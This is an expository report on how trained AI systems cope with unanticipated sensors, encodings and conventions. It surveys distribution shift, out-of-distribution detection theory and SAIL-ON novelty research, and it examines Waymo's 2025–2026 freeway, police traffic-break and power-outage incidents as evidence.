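# Unanticipated input channels and recovery from failure in AI systems

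## The concern and the terms it uses

An AI system receives information through a limited set of sensors and data feeds and interprets it using what it learned in training. Important evidence can also arrive in a form that nobody prepared the system for, such as readings from an instrument that engineers added later or a warning in a language missing from the training data. A system that cannot use such evidence may fail to foresee a disaster or to recover after something has gone wrong.

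The computer scientist Pat Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, imagines an unmanned underwater vehicle designed to work near the surface along a coast, with control software that has reliable expertise for that setting. The vehicle then enters a region with different physical characteristics, where unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, sonar echoes are distorted, and strong currents could drag it off course. Near a volcanic vent, it encounters upward currents it has no model of and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. Langley writes that a fully autonomous vehicle would detect that these conditions fall outside its expertise and adapt fast enough to "prevent disaster and continue its mission".

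Those are separate demands, since a vehicle could meet the first without the second by surfacing and waiting for a ship. The example also includes two kinds of problem. The sonar is a familiar sensor whose readings no longer mean what they used to. The battery chemistry may have no sensor at all, in which case the only sign of the problem is a voltage that falls too fast.

Langley restates the story as a problem. An agent has expertise that is good enough for some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade its performance. It must work out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make its performance acceptable again. Because its experience is limited, the agent cannot relearn everything from scratch. Langley divides the task among four components, for performance, monitoring, diagnosis and repair.

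### From a signal to an action

A trained system goes from sensing to action in four steps. A sensor converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal. An encoding turns that signal into numbers or symbols in a set format. The trained part of the system, today usually a neural network, converts this input into a representation, the internal form in which the system holds its inputs and its estimates about the world. A decision step then picks an action. In a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane, light becomes a grid of pixel values, then an estimate of where the lane markings are, then a steering angle.

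Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) use nearly the same scheme in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* and explain why it has limits. An agent could meet endless situations, but developers have limited money and training time, so they make assumptions about where the system will operate. Those assumptions constrain what its sensors can observe and which features it can compute.

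*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives the scheme a compact mathematical form. Let *w* be the state of the world at some moment and *x* what the agent observes. A perceptual operator *P* maps *w* to *x*, so *x* = *P*(*w*), and *x* never has more dimensions than *w* and usually has fewer. A second function takes *x* and the agent's current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. The agent has access to the world only through *x*. If two states of the world differ only in a region that *P* does not process, the agent cannot tell them apart.

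The worked example is CartPole, a standard test problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The world state includes gravity, the two masses, the length of the pole and the force of each push. The program receives four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. If gravity changes, the program could only infer the change from the way the pole moves, because it receives no measurement of gravity.

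In most deployed systems, the first three steps stay as they were when training ended. The sensors are hardware, the encoding is software that the developers wrote, and the network's learned weights do not change in use. The internal state does change from moment to moment, and in a language model it includes the text the model is currently working on. The first three steps stay fixed because of how companies build and run these systems. The mathematics does not require it, and Boult and colleagues let both of their functions vary with time. Learning after release usually goes through the developers. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driverless cars, where the fleet collects data and the developers use it to retrain the software. The cars then receive the new version, and none of them learns by itself on the road.

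An agent that can write and run programs has some control over the encoding step, because it can build a converter when it needs one and turn, for instance, an unfamiliar data file into text that it can read. It still has only the sensors and feeds it can reach.

### Three levels of an input channel

An input channel is a route by which information reaches a system. It has three levels: a physical sensor or data feed, an encoding, and a convention that gives the signals their meaning. A channel is unanticipated when design and training did not prepare the system for it at one or more of these levels.

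Novelty at the level of the sensor occurs, for example, when a family connects a carbon monoxide detector to a home-automation system that has only dealt with thermostats and smoke alarms. The gas was always a possible danger, but the system has never received a reading of it.

The problem can lie in the encoding alone, as when a new phone saves photographs in a file format that an old computer cannot open. The camera works and the scene is ordinary, but the computer lacks the decoder.

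The convention can change while everything else stays the same. In Britain, a driver who flashes the headlights often means "go ahead", but in some other countries the same flash means the driver does not intend to stop. A visitor sees the flash clearly but draws the wrong conclusion.

These cases tend to go wrong in different ways. A missing sensor provides no input. An unfamiliar encoding often produces an error message or obvious garbage, which at least makes the problem visible. A changed convention is probably the hardest of the three to catch, because the input is well-formed and the system confidently misreads it. The distorted sonar on Langley's vehicle is a case of this third kind, since the delay of an echo indicates distance only if sound travels through the water as expected.

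Whether a channel counts as unanticipated depends on the system. The carbon monoxide reading is routine for a controller whose makers planned for it. Researchers disagree about whether to define novelty in this relative way. SAIL-ON, a programme that the US Defense Department's research agency ran from 2019 to 2023, defined novelty as situations that violate the assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. *NovPhy* (2023), a paper on a testbed for physical reasoning, repeats that definition. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty by the change in the environment, so that researchers can compare two agents with different histories on the "same" novelty. That is sensible for a contest, but the relative definition is the useful one for input channels, because the concern is what a particular system can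 take in.

Novelty does not always impair performance. Boult and colleagues ran a near-optimal CartPole program that kept its old model while they changed its environment. It balanced the pole just as well as before over a reasonable range of changes to gravity or to the pole's length. A steady sideways force on the cart did worsen its performance, because the force changed which push was correct.

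### Failure, safe stop and recovery

Engineers who study computer dependability have a settled vocabulary for things going wrong, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard statement of it. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. On the underwater vehicle, sonar equations that do not fit the new water are a fault, the wrong position estimate they produce is an error, and the vehicle's departure from its route is a failure. A failure is catastrophic, or in plain words a disaster, when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or beyond comparison with it.

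In this taxonomy, a system can fail while complying fully with its specification if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The specification can also omit part of the environment or a fault that the system should guard against. When an input channel is unanticipated, the cause is often an omission of this kind, which testing against the specification cannot expose.

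Recovery means returning to acceptable performance of the original task, so a safe stop does not count as recovery. The formal term for a safe stop in automated driving is "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a driver or an automated system brings about to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. A car that has pulled over and stopped has not recovered, even if stopping was the right decision. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task-consistent recovery" to mean that the agent revises its strategy in response to the changed condition and completes its original task, by whatever route. In the paper's example, a program expects to save its work in a certain folder and finds that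 the folder has become read-only. The program has recovered if it restores write access and finishes the job.

Wray and colleagues also criticize safe stops and similar fallbacks, such as a drone returning to base when it meets something strange, because designers must decide beforehand what the fallback is and which situations trigger it. Its success therefore depends on the same kind of assumption that the strange situation may have violated.

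Anticipating a disaster and recovering from one also differ, mainly in the evidence available. Before a failure, performance may still be normal, so the warning may exist only in the unfamiliar channel. After a failure, the drop in performance is itself evidence, and it usually comes through a channel that the system already monitors. Holder and colleagues give the example of game-playing programs that face a new style of attack, where worse results help reveal that something has changed. But some failures are irreversible. A vehicle with dead batteries gets no second attempt, and Wray and colleagues put survival first among their requirements because a single failure may destroy the agent. In such cases, the system has to rely mainly on anticipation.

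### The argument in five premises

The concern rests on five claims.

1. Some serious failures come with evidence in a form that nobody provided for.
2. A system cannot act on evidence that its sensors, features or hypotheses cannot express.
3. Trained systems are limited in their ability to take in new kinds of input.
4. Recovery requires turning such evidence into a diagnosis and a new plan.
5. Other safeguards, such as spare sensors, safe stops and human operators, do not cover all of these cases.

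If all five hold, some disasters will happen, or go unrepaired, even though evidence that could have helped was available. No single author puts the argument in quite this form, though Wray and colleagues come closest to the whole. It is a reconstruction from several literatures, including Peter Cariani's work on devices with fixed sensors and work by Joel Lehman and colleagues on unknown unknowns in machine learning.

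The first and fifth premises are claims about the world that only real failures can settle. The third is the most likely to go out of date because it concerns present technology. The second covers two situations that call for different remedies. Wray and colleagues illustrate one with a self-driving vehicle near a volcano that cannot distinguish lava from rocks, and so plans its way around both in the same manner. Their example of the other is a camera-based lane-following system that never met snow in training. The camera's pixels contain what the system needs to follow a snowy road, but the system's features were not made for them. Better hardware might help with the lava but would probably do little for the snow. Boult and colleagues have matching terms for the two situations. They call a novelty "imperceptible" if it makes no relevant difference to what the agent observes, and "ignored"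 if the difference is there but the agent does not register it as new.

The fourth premise is open to a more serious objection. Holder and colleagues report that in the SAIL-ON trials an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change, and that methods for characterising the novelty did not significantly improve adaptation. Some agents carried on as before because their approach never relied on the detail that had changed. An agent can also recover without a diagnosis by trying alternatives until one works, though this takes time and mistakes must be recoverable. The premise is most defensible for failures in which the old strategy has stopped working and blind trial is too slow or too dangerous.

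### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the concern is that trained systems cannot recover from such failures unless their developers retrain them. One clear counterexample would refute it. The weak version is that they recover less often than they would if the same evidence came in a familiar form. Testing this requires comparing how often systems recover with each form of evidence.

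Both versions of the concern have been around for some time. *Ontologies for reasoning about failures in AI systems* (Schmill et al., 2007) included both when it called a system brittle if unanticipated disturbances cause "significant losses in performance, or worse, complete system failure". DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the announcement that launched SAIL-ON, came close to the strong version for unexpected change in general. It described existing AI systems as "unable to adapt" when something significant and unexpected occurs, and as applying outmoded techniques until someone retrains them.

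That no longer holds as a general claim about change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports how eleven algorithms that learn by trial and error responded to a sudden change in a simulated door-and-key problem. Their performance often dropped and then rose as they learned the new rules, though not always to the old level. However, these algorithms kept learning after the change, and a vehicle beside a volcanic vent may not have time to do so.

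Singh and colleagues tested language-model agents without retraining them. They took computer tasks that a capable model had already solved, found an assumption the solution relied on, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. They kept the instruction and the test for success the same and did not tell the agents about the change. The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the altered ones. On the set of tasks where the seven models did best, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, a gap of 30.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven on the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The lowest score on any set was Mistral-Large-3's 6.9%, down from 21.1%, on a harder set. Every model's success rate fell but none reached zero, as expected under the weak version.

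The test's design limits what these results show. Singh and colleagues kept an altered task only if the original reference solution failed on it and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once. The first condition ensures that the change did some damage, and the second excludes any change from which that model never recovered. The agents also encountered the changes as text in a computer terminal, a channel they already knew how to read. The results are therefore enough to reject a blanket claim that trained systems cannot adapt, but they do not show how often such systems recover when the channel itself is new.

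## Distribution shift, unknown classes and new kinds of input

Most research on how trained systems cope with change keeps the input channel fixed and varies what comes through it. Researchers call the result distribution shift, a statistical difference between the training data and the data in use. The theory specifies exactly what changes and what stays the same, so it also shows where a new sensor falls outside its scope.

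### Changes within one input space

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of the training data, p_train(x, y), and that of the data in use, p_test(x, y). Here x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer for it, such as "pedestrian ahead".

Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not the correct answer for a given input, so p(x) differs between training and test while p(y | x) stays the same. This happens when a driving system that learned mostly by day is used mostly at night. Label shift changes how often each label occurs, so p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Concept shift changes p(y | x), the correct answer for a given input, as when a driving system moves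 to a country where a headlight flash has a different meaning.

A standard remedy for covariate shift is to count some training examples more heavily than others. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

If 90% of the training images show daytime and 10% show night, but the two will be equally common in use, each day image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each night image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. Day and night images then each contribute half of the total weight, which matches their shares in use.

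The method degrades quickly as the two distributions become less similar. If only one training image in a thousand showed night, that image would get a weight of 500 and account for about half the total weight of a thousand-image training set. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, warns that the variance of such estimates can be very large or even infinite. It also notes that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without knowing the correct answers in the new setting, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

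For snow that never appeared in training, p_train(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. A network trained on clear roads may still work in a light dusting because enough of the lane edges remain visible. But that depends on how the network generalises, and reweighting the old data can't improve or measure its performance on snow.

### Unknown classes, missing modalities and new ones

The formulas so far assume that the list of possible answers is complete. A standard classifier has K outputs, and a function called softmax turns them into K probabilities that add up to one. If a classifier for cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane, it must divide all the probability between cat and dog. Open-set recognition is the task of rejecting such inputs, in effect by adding a (K + 1)th answer, "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting inputs whose highest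 probability is low helps somewhat, but does not solve the problem of "fooling images", which look meaningless to people and still produce a confident answer.

The aeroplane still reaches the system as pixels from a camera it has always had. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the programme's full call for proposals, makes a related criticism of open-set methods, which could pick out letters mixed into a set of digits, or animal species absent from training, but did not apply to changes in environment, task, context or goals.

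A modality is a kind of input, such as images or radar. When one goes missing, a system designed for a pair of inputs (x₁, x₂) receives only x₁. The meaning of x₁ doesn't change, and developers can prepare for the loss by occasionally hiding each sensor's input during training. But if the software replaces the missing input with zeros, the network may be unable to distinguish a failed radar from one that detects nothing.

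A new modality adds a reading z from a space Z that was not part of the system's input. The trained function is defined only on X, so it has no value at z. Reweighting also fails, for a more basic reason than it does with snow. A snowy image is an element of X with zero training probability, but z is not in X, so p_train is undefined at z and there is no training probability to reweight.

The old inputs may also look normal. In the home-automation system with a new carbon monoxide detector, the temperature and smoke readings on the night of a leak can follow the training distribution exactly, so monitoring X will not reveal a shift. Only the detector's reading, z, indicates the leak. The probability of danger might be one in a million under p(y | x) but close to one under p(y | x, z).

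The sharpness of this difference in kind depends on how engineers define the input space. If they convert every reading to text, the line "carbon monoxide 400 ppm" is a valid input for a language model, and the new sensor becomes a case like snow, which is rare or absent in training but can still be represented. The model may even interpret the line correctly, because its training text probably discussed carbon monoxide. An unlabelled voltage converted to text would also be valid input, but far less useful. In *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, a talk on the lessons of SAIL-ON, Scheirer (2024) raised the possibility of converting all data to one format, such as a spectrogram, which displays a signal's frequencies over time, but added that no feature representation yet applied universally.

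### How the safety agendas framed the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the goal of "robustness to distributional change" as a model that often performs well on a new distribution and can recognise when it is performing badly. Its main example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that makes many errors on noisy ones but remains highly confident. Another example is a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

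The agenda also considers what a system should do after detection. It could ask a person, though it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. An agent that can act has more options, such as moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear well or trying a risky procedure on a small scale first. Most of these options improve the evidence from a channel the agent already uses. The agenda does not discuss agents that start using a different channel.

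Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put more weight on rare and extreme events. They note that a stop sign can be tilted, partly hidden, shown on an LED display, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer who does not want anyone to stop. They argue that models will need to adapt to a changing world and improve from new experience, because training cannot anticipate everything. They also say the central difficulty in detecting anomalies is that existing methods struggle to find representations that work well for anomalies nobody has seen before.

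The survey by Liu and colleagues follows the older framing. It sorts the causes of shift into selection bias, spurious correlation (a pattern in the training data that does not hold elsewhere) and label shift, and its basic notation uses one input variable, X, for both training and use. A practical reason for this framing is that a benchmark has to use inputs that the model under test can accept, which excludes most new sensors.

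### How a detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs that do not come from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the two most common families of detector, both of which reuse a trained classifier. The first part of the classifier turns the input x into a list of numbers e(x), called its features. The last layer turns those features into one raw score, or logit, per class.

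Feature-based methods measure how far e(x) lies from the training features. The Mahalanobis method, for example, computes the average feature vector μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the training features vary. The distance of a new input is

min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

and the detector flags the input if this distance exceeds a threshold. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less importance to directions in which the training features already vary widely.

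Confidence-based methods use the logits. The simplest flags an input if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 0.94, while logits of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.42, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first input and flag the second.

Both kinds of score depend on x only through e(x), so two inputs with the same features get the same score, however different the inputs are. The perceptual operator of Boult and colleagues imposes the same limit one step earlier, since a difference that never reaches x cannot reach e(x). A detector can therefore use only the information that the sensors deliver and the network keeps. Training does not reward a classifier for keeping details that do not help it separate its known classes.

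Li and colleagues showed the effect with a small network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis method achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The network had not learned features that separate dogs from cats, because its training task did not require them.

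Larger models reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on their hard test set. A more flexible classifier might have found further differences, but this result is still a generous estimate of what current detectors can achieve.

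Confidence has another weakness. A low top probability means that no known class clearly stands out, but one can stand out even when the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested detectors on 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data helps mainly with inputs that resemble those examples. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

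Another approach is to model the probability density of the training data and flag inputs with a low density. Li and colleagues object that density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. For example, recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its density by 100, although the length is the same. This is awkward for unfamiliar channels, because a change of encoding alone can change the score.

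Detectors are still useful for some inputs. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), distance-based methods easily detect inputs far from the training data but struggle with nearer ones, partly because some unusual training examples lie closer to those inputs than to other training examples. But Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that detectors for large images could not reliably flag even random noise, which should be an easy case.

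### When detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first answers within standard learning theory to whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. In the paper's setting, a learner trains only on familiar examples, but in use an unknown share α of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar source. Detection is learnable over a set of possible situations if, as the training sample grows, one algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of rules allows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

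When familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, a learner can't be sure of finding a detection rule close to the best possible one. Suppose, in an extreme case, that both sources always produce the same grey image, and that a fraction α of the inputs are unfamiliar. A rule that accepts the image has an error rate of α, and a rule that rejects it has an error rate of 1 − α. The better choice depends on whether α is above or below one half, but the training data are the same in either case. Whichever rule the learner chooses will be far from the best for some values of α. Fang and colleagues proved that if the unfamiliar data can be anything, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of rules.

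Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, they may lie arbitrarily close together. If they can, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image 32 pixels square, with 256 levels per colour, has 256 to the power of 3,072 possible values, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

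The positive results of Fang and colleagues require additional assumptions. With a suitable family of rules, detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates the familiar data from the unfamiliar. It is also learnable when the familiar data come from one of a finite number of distributions, provided a single rule can come close to the best possible result on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data at once. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to a ranking measure like AUROC and again concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

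Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the sample size needed could vary from one distribution to another, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection was still not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar data were separate but could be arbitrarily close. A gap of some minimum distance between them made detection learnable under the relaxed definition, and also under the stricter one if the familiar data occupied a bounded region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice than the older theorems imply because real data often have such helpful properties. However, the gap may exist only in a network's features, and the network in the dog experiment had no such gap between dogs and cats.

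All of these theorems assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie in the same space X. A new sensor can be easy to detect, since ordinary software can report that an unknown device has connected or that a message has an unknown type. The system then has to work out what the readings mean, which can be harder.

### SAIL-ON's types of novelty

SAIL-ON defined novelty by the assumptions that a situation violates, which in principle covers assumptions about input channels. In its call, DARPA criticised well-known game-playing programs for learning from data "with no changes to input or output features". It also included a provisional hierarchy of novelty types and invited corrections. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the later version, which has eight levels. Each level covers new classes, attributes or representations of the thing it names. The examples below apply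 the levels to a driverless car.

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | An unfamiliar type of road barrier |
| 2. Agents | Things that act by choice | A robot that directs traffic |
| 3. Actions | Behaviour of other agents | Cyclists adopt a new hand signal |
| 4. Relations | Static relationships between entities | Traffic lights set into the road surface |
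| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Drivers begin to merge in strict alternation |
| 6. Rules | Constraints that affect everything | Traffic moves to the other side of the road |
| 7. Goals | What other agents want | A driver tries to trap the car |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent chose to cause | A flood covers the road |

Every level describes the world outside the agent rather than the agent's own sensors. The definitions come closest to covering an unanticipated input channel when they use the word "representations."

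*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a SAIL-ON testbed that simulates Monopoly and changes the game while programs are playing it. An attribute novelty might turn the blue property Boardwalk lime green, which puts it in a colour group of its own and lets its owner build there without buying the neighbouring property. A representation novelty is a "change in how entities and features are specified", such as turning the screen upside down in the video game Angry Birds. Kejriwal and Thomas judged this type "less relevant" to GNOME because the simulator is symbolic and not visual.

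That was a reasonable choice for a test of strategy, but symbolic systems have encodings too. A simulator could rename the fields in its messages or report cash in another currency. GNOME's public demonstration labels only one novelty "representation", and it stretches chosen squares, such as the two tax squares, to five spaces each. This changes the game itself, since players then pay the tax more often. Before formal evaluations, the organisers also typically ran each agent to check that it did not crash, to minimise what they called syntactic issues. An unfamiliar encoding often causes such failures, so this check probably removed some relevant cases before scoring.

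Scheirer listed it as an open question whether the hierarchy has any theoretical basis. Two borderline cases show how much depends on the definition.

### An infrared camera and a new script

Suppose a mechanic replaces a car's camera with a thermal infrared one that delivers frames of the same size and encoding. Every frame is a valid x, so formally this is distribution shift. The images look different, and the convention for interpreting pixels has also changed, because a bright patch used to indicate a pale or well-lit surface and now indicates a warm one.

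The definitions of novelty give different answers for the new thermal camera. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* recognises changes to the dynamics of the environment and changes to the process that generates scenarios, and neither has occurred in the street outside. Under SAIL-ON's definition, the change is novel if the agent's model assumes that brightness comes from visible light. The change is hard to place in the hierarchy because the levels are meant to be mutually exclusive, and the new camera changes the representation of objects, agents and everything else at once. A detector may well flag the thermal frames, but its score does not indicate that they show heat.

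A text system that learned Serbian only in Cyrillic might receive a warning in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses. The words and their meanings are familiar, and only the encoding is new. If the software replaces every unknown character with the same placeholder, different warnings with the same pattern of word lengths become identical before they reach the network. If the system processes raw bytes, the warning is a valid input that has almost no probability under the training distribution.

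In practice, it matters more whether the new input can be converted into a familiar one without losing the evidence. A short table of letters can convert nearly all Serbian text. No table can turn a thermal image into a colour photograph, because heat and colour are different properties of a scene. A converter that guesses the colours may discard the heat information that made the new camera useful. A carbon monoxide reading has no counterpart among temperature and smoke readings, so the home-automation system would need a new rule that connects the gas to danger.

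## Real failures and the signals that came with them

The first premise is that some serious failures come with evidence in a form that nobody planned for. This is a claim about real events, whereas the thermal camera and the Serbian warning are hypothetical. A case supports the premise only if the evidence existed early enough to use, the system lacked a sensor, encoding or convention for it, and using it would probably have helped.

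Two of the cases here concern Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The others involve an airliner and a helicopter on Mars. The software on both aircraft interpreted a fixed set of sensors in a fixed way, though neither aircraft flew with a trained neural network.

### Freeway closures and a traffic break

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered an area where crews were working. Waymo described both sets of events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

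Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software did not recognise the zone, the cameras captured the cones but the software never represented the lane as closed. If it recognised the zone and still gave more weight to another hazard, the error was in the decision step, regardless of how the closure was marked. Waymo did not tell the regulator how many of the seven cars had each problem. It was more definite about Phoenix, where it said the cars had not recognised the signs.

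A system can fail to recognise a sign that it was designed to handle. Cones and closure signs are an old convention, and any camera can pick them up. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also treats construction zones as part of the cars' operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a maker intends its system to drive, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The design therefore covered this kind of signal. There is no public information on whether the training data covered these layouts. If it did not, the gap was an ordinary distribution shift within a familiar channel.

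People carried out the recovery, which took weeks. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. From 16 June, the company installed software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. According to NHTSA, Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. Planned closures are scheduled before any cones are on the road, so a fleet can use the schedule as evidence of a closure without having to recognise a sign.

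The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or an injury. Before these incidents, the company already knew about the signal and its engineers had worked specifically on recognising construction zones, so they are poor evidence for the premise.

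An incident on 6 November is a better candidate. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was on the road. In this routine manoeuvre, patrol cars slow or stop the vehicles behind them. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a driverless Waymo approached the stopped line, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo settled back into its lane. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

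The car found a real gap and steered toward it, so its sensors and encoding probably worked. If anything was unfamiliar, it was the convention that nobody may pass a row of patrol cars during a traffic break, even if there is room and the road ahead looks clear. Software that treats the patrol cars as slow vehicles would classify the gap as a way through.

There is no public record of whether Waymo had trained or tested its software on traffic breaks. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to NHTSA's record, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. It might not detect that on a freeway with debris. The hesitation doesn't settle the question either, because a car might hesitate if it partly understood the roadblock or if it was only unsure that it would fit through the gap.

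The officers achieved the recovery by improvising with their cruisers. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so the company's remote staff did not coordinate with the officers giving the signal.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the department cited the traffic break and a 5 November incident in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. On 20 November it issued two recalls, which dealt with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs the traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

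Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In the intersection cases, cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had corrected the software before filing the recall. For the closed lanes, Waymo had no correction at the end of November and kept the cars off freeways, which is a safe stop applied to a whole fleet. The cars could still carry passengers on city streets, but they had not recovered the ability to do the task that failed.

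These incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving record. In September 2026 the company reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had roughly 1,025. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

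Such averages mostly reflect ordinary driving. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers overall and still handle a police roadblock worse, because most people recognise one at once. The record shows that failures of this kind have so far been rare and harmless for Waymo. That matters for a premise about serious failures, because a car driving among road workers at freeway speed is a serious danger but not in itself a disaster.

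### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company had designed its software to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when the software has low confidence in a choice, the car may send a request for a person at Waymo to confirm it. With so many lights out at once, these requests arrived in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog. Some cars blocked already congested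 streets while they waited for an answer.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says the step worked well in smaller power cuts. The company doesn't say how many requests there were, how many staff answered them or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't tell how overloaded the staff were. The weakness was that one event made many cars request confirmation for the same reason at the same time, and they all depended on the same pool of staff.

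The cars could also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, staff might have to move some cars before others could leave. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

At a single intersection, everything about the signal was familiar, including the sensor, the encoding and the convention. But an individual car lacked information about how far the power cut extended. A camera at one corner shows one dark traffic light, which could be a local fault or part of a failure across a third of the city. The difference affects how the car should behave, because in a widespread failure a request for help is likely to wait in a long queue.

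Waymo responded by giving its cars "specific power outage context" so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In this report's terms, the company added an input channel, or at least made more use of one. The power cut therefore gives the premise some support at the level of the data feed, but the support is limited because Waymo could also have reduced the backlog with more staff or with software that sent fewer confirmation requests.

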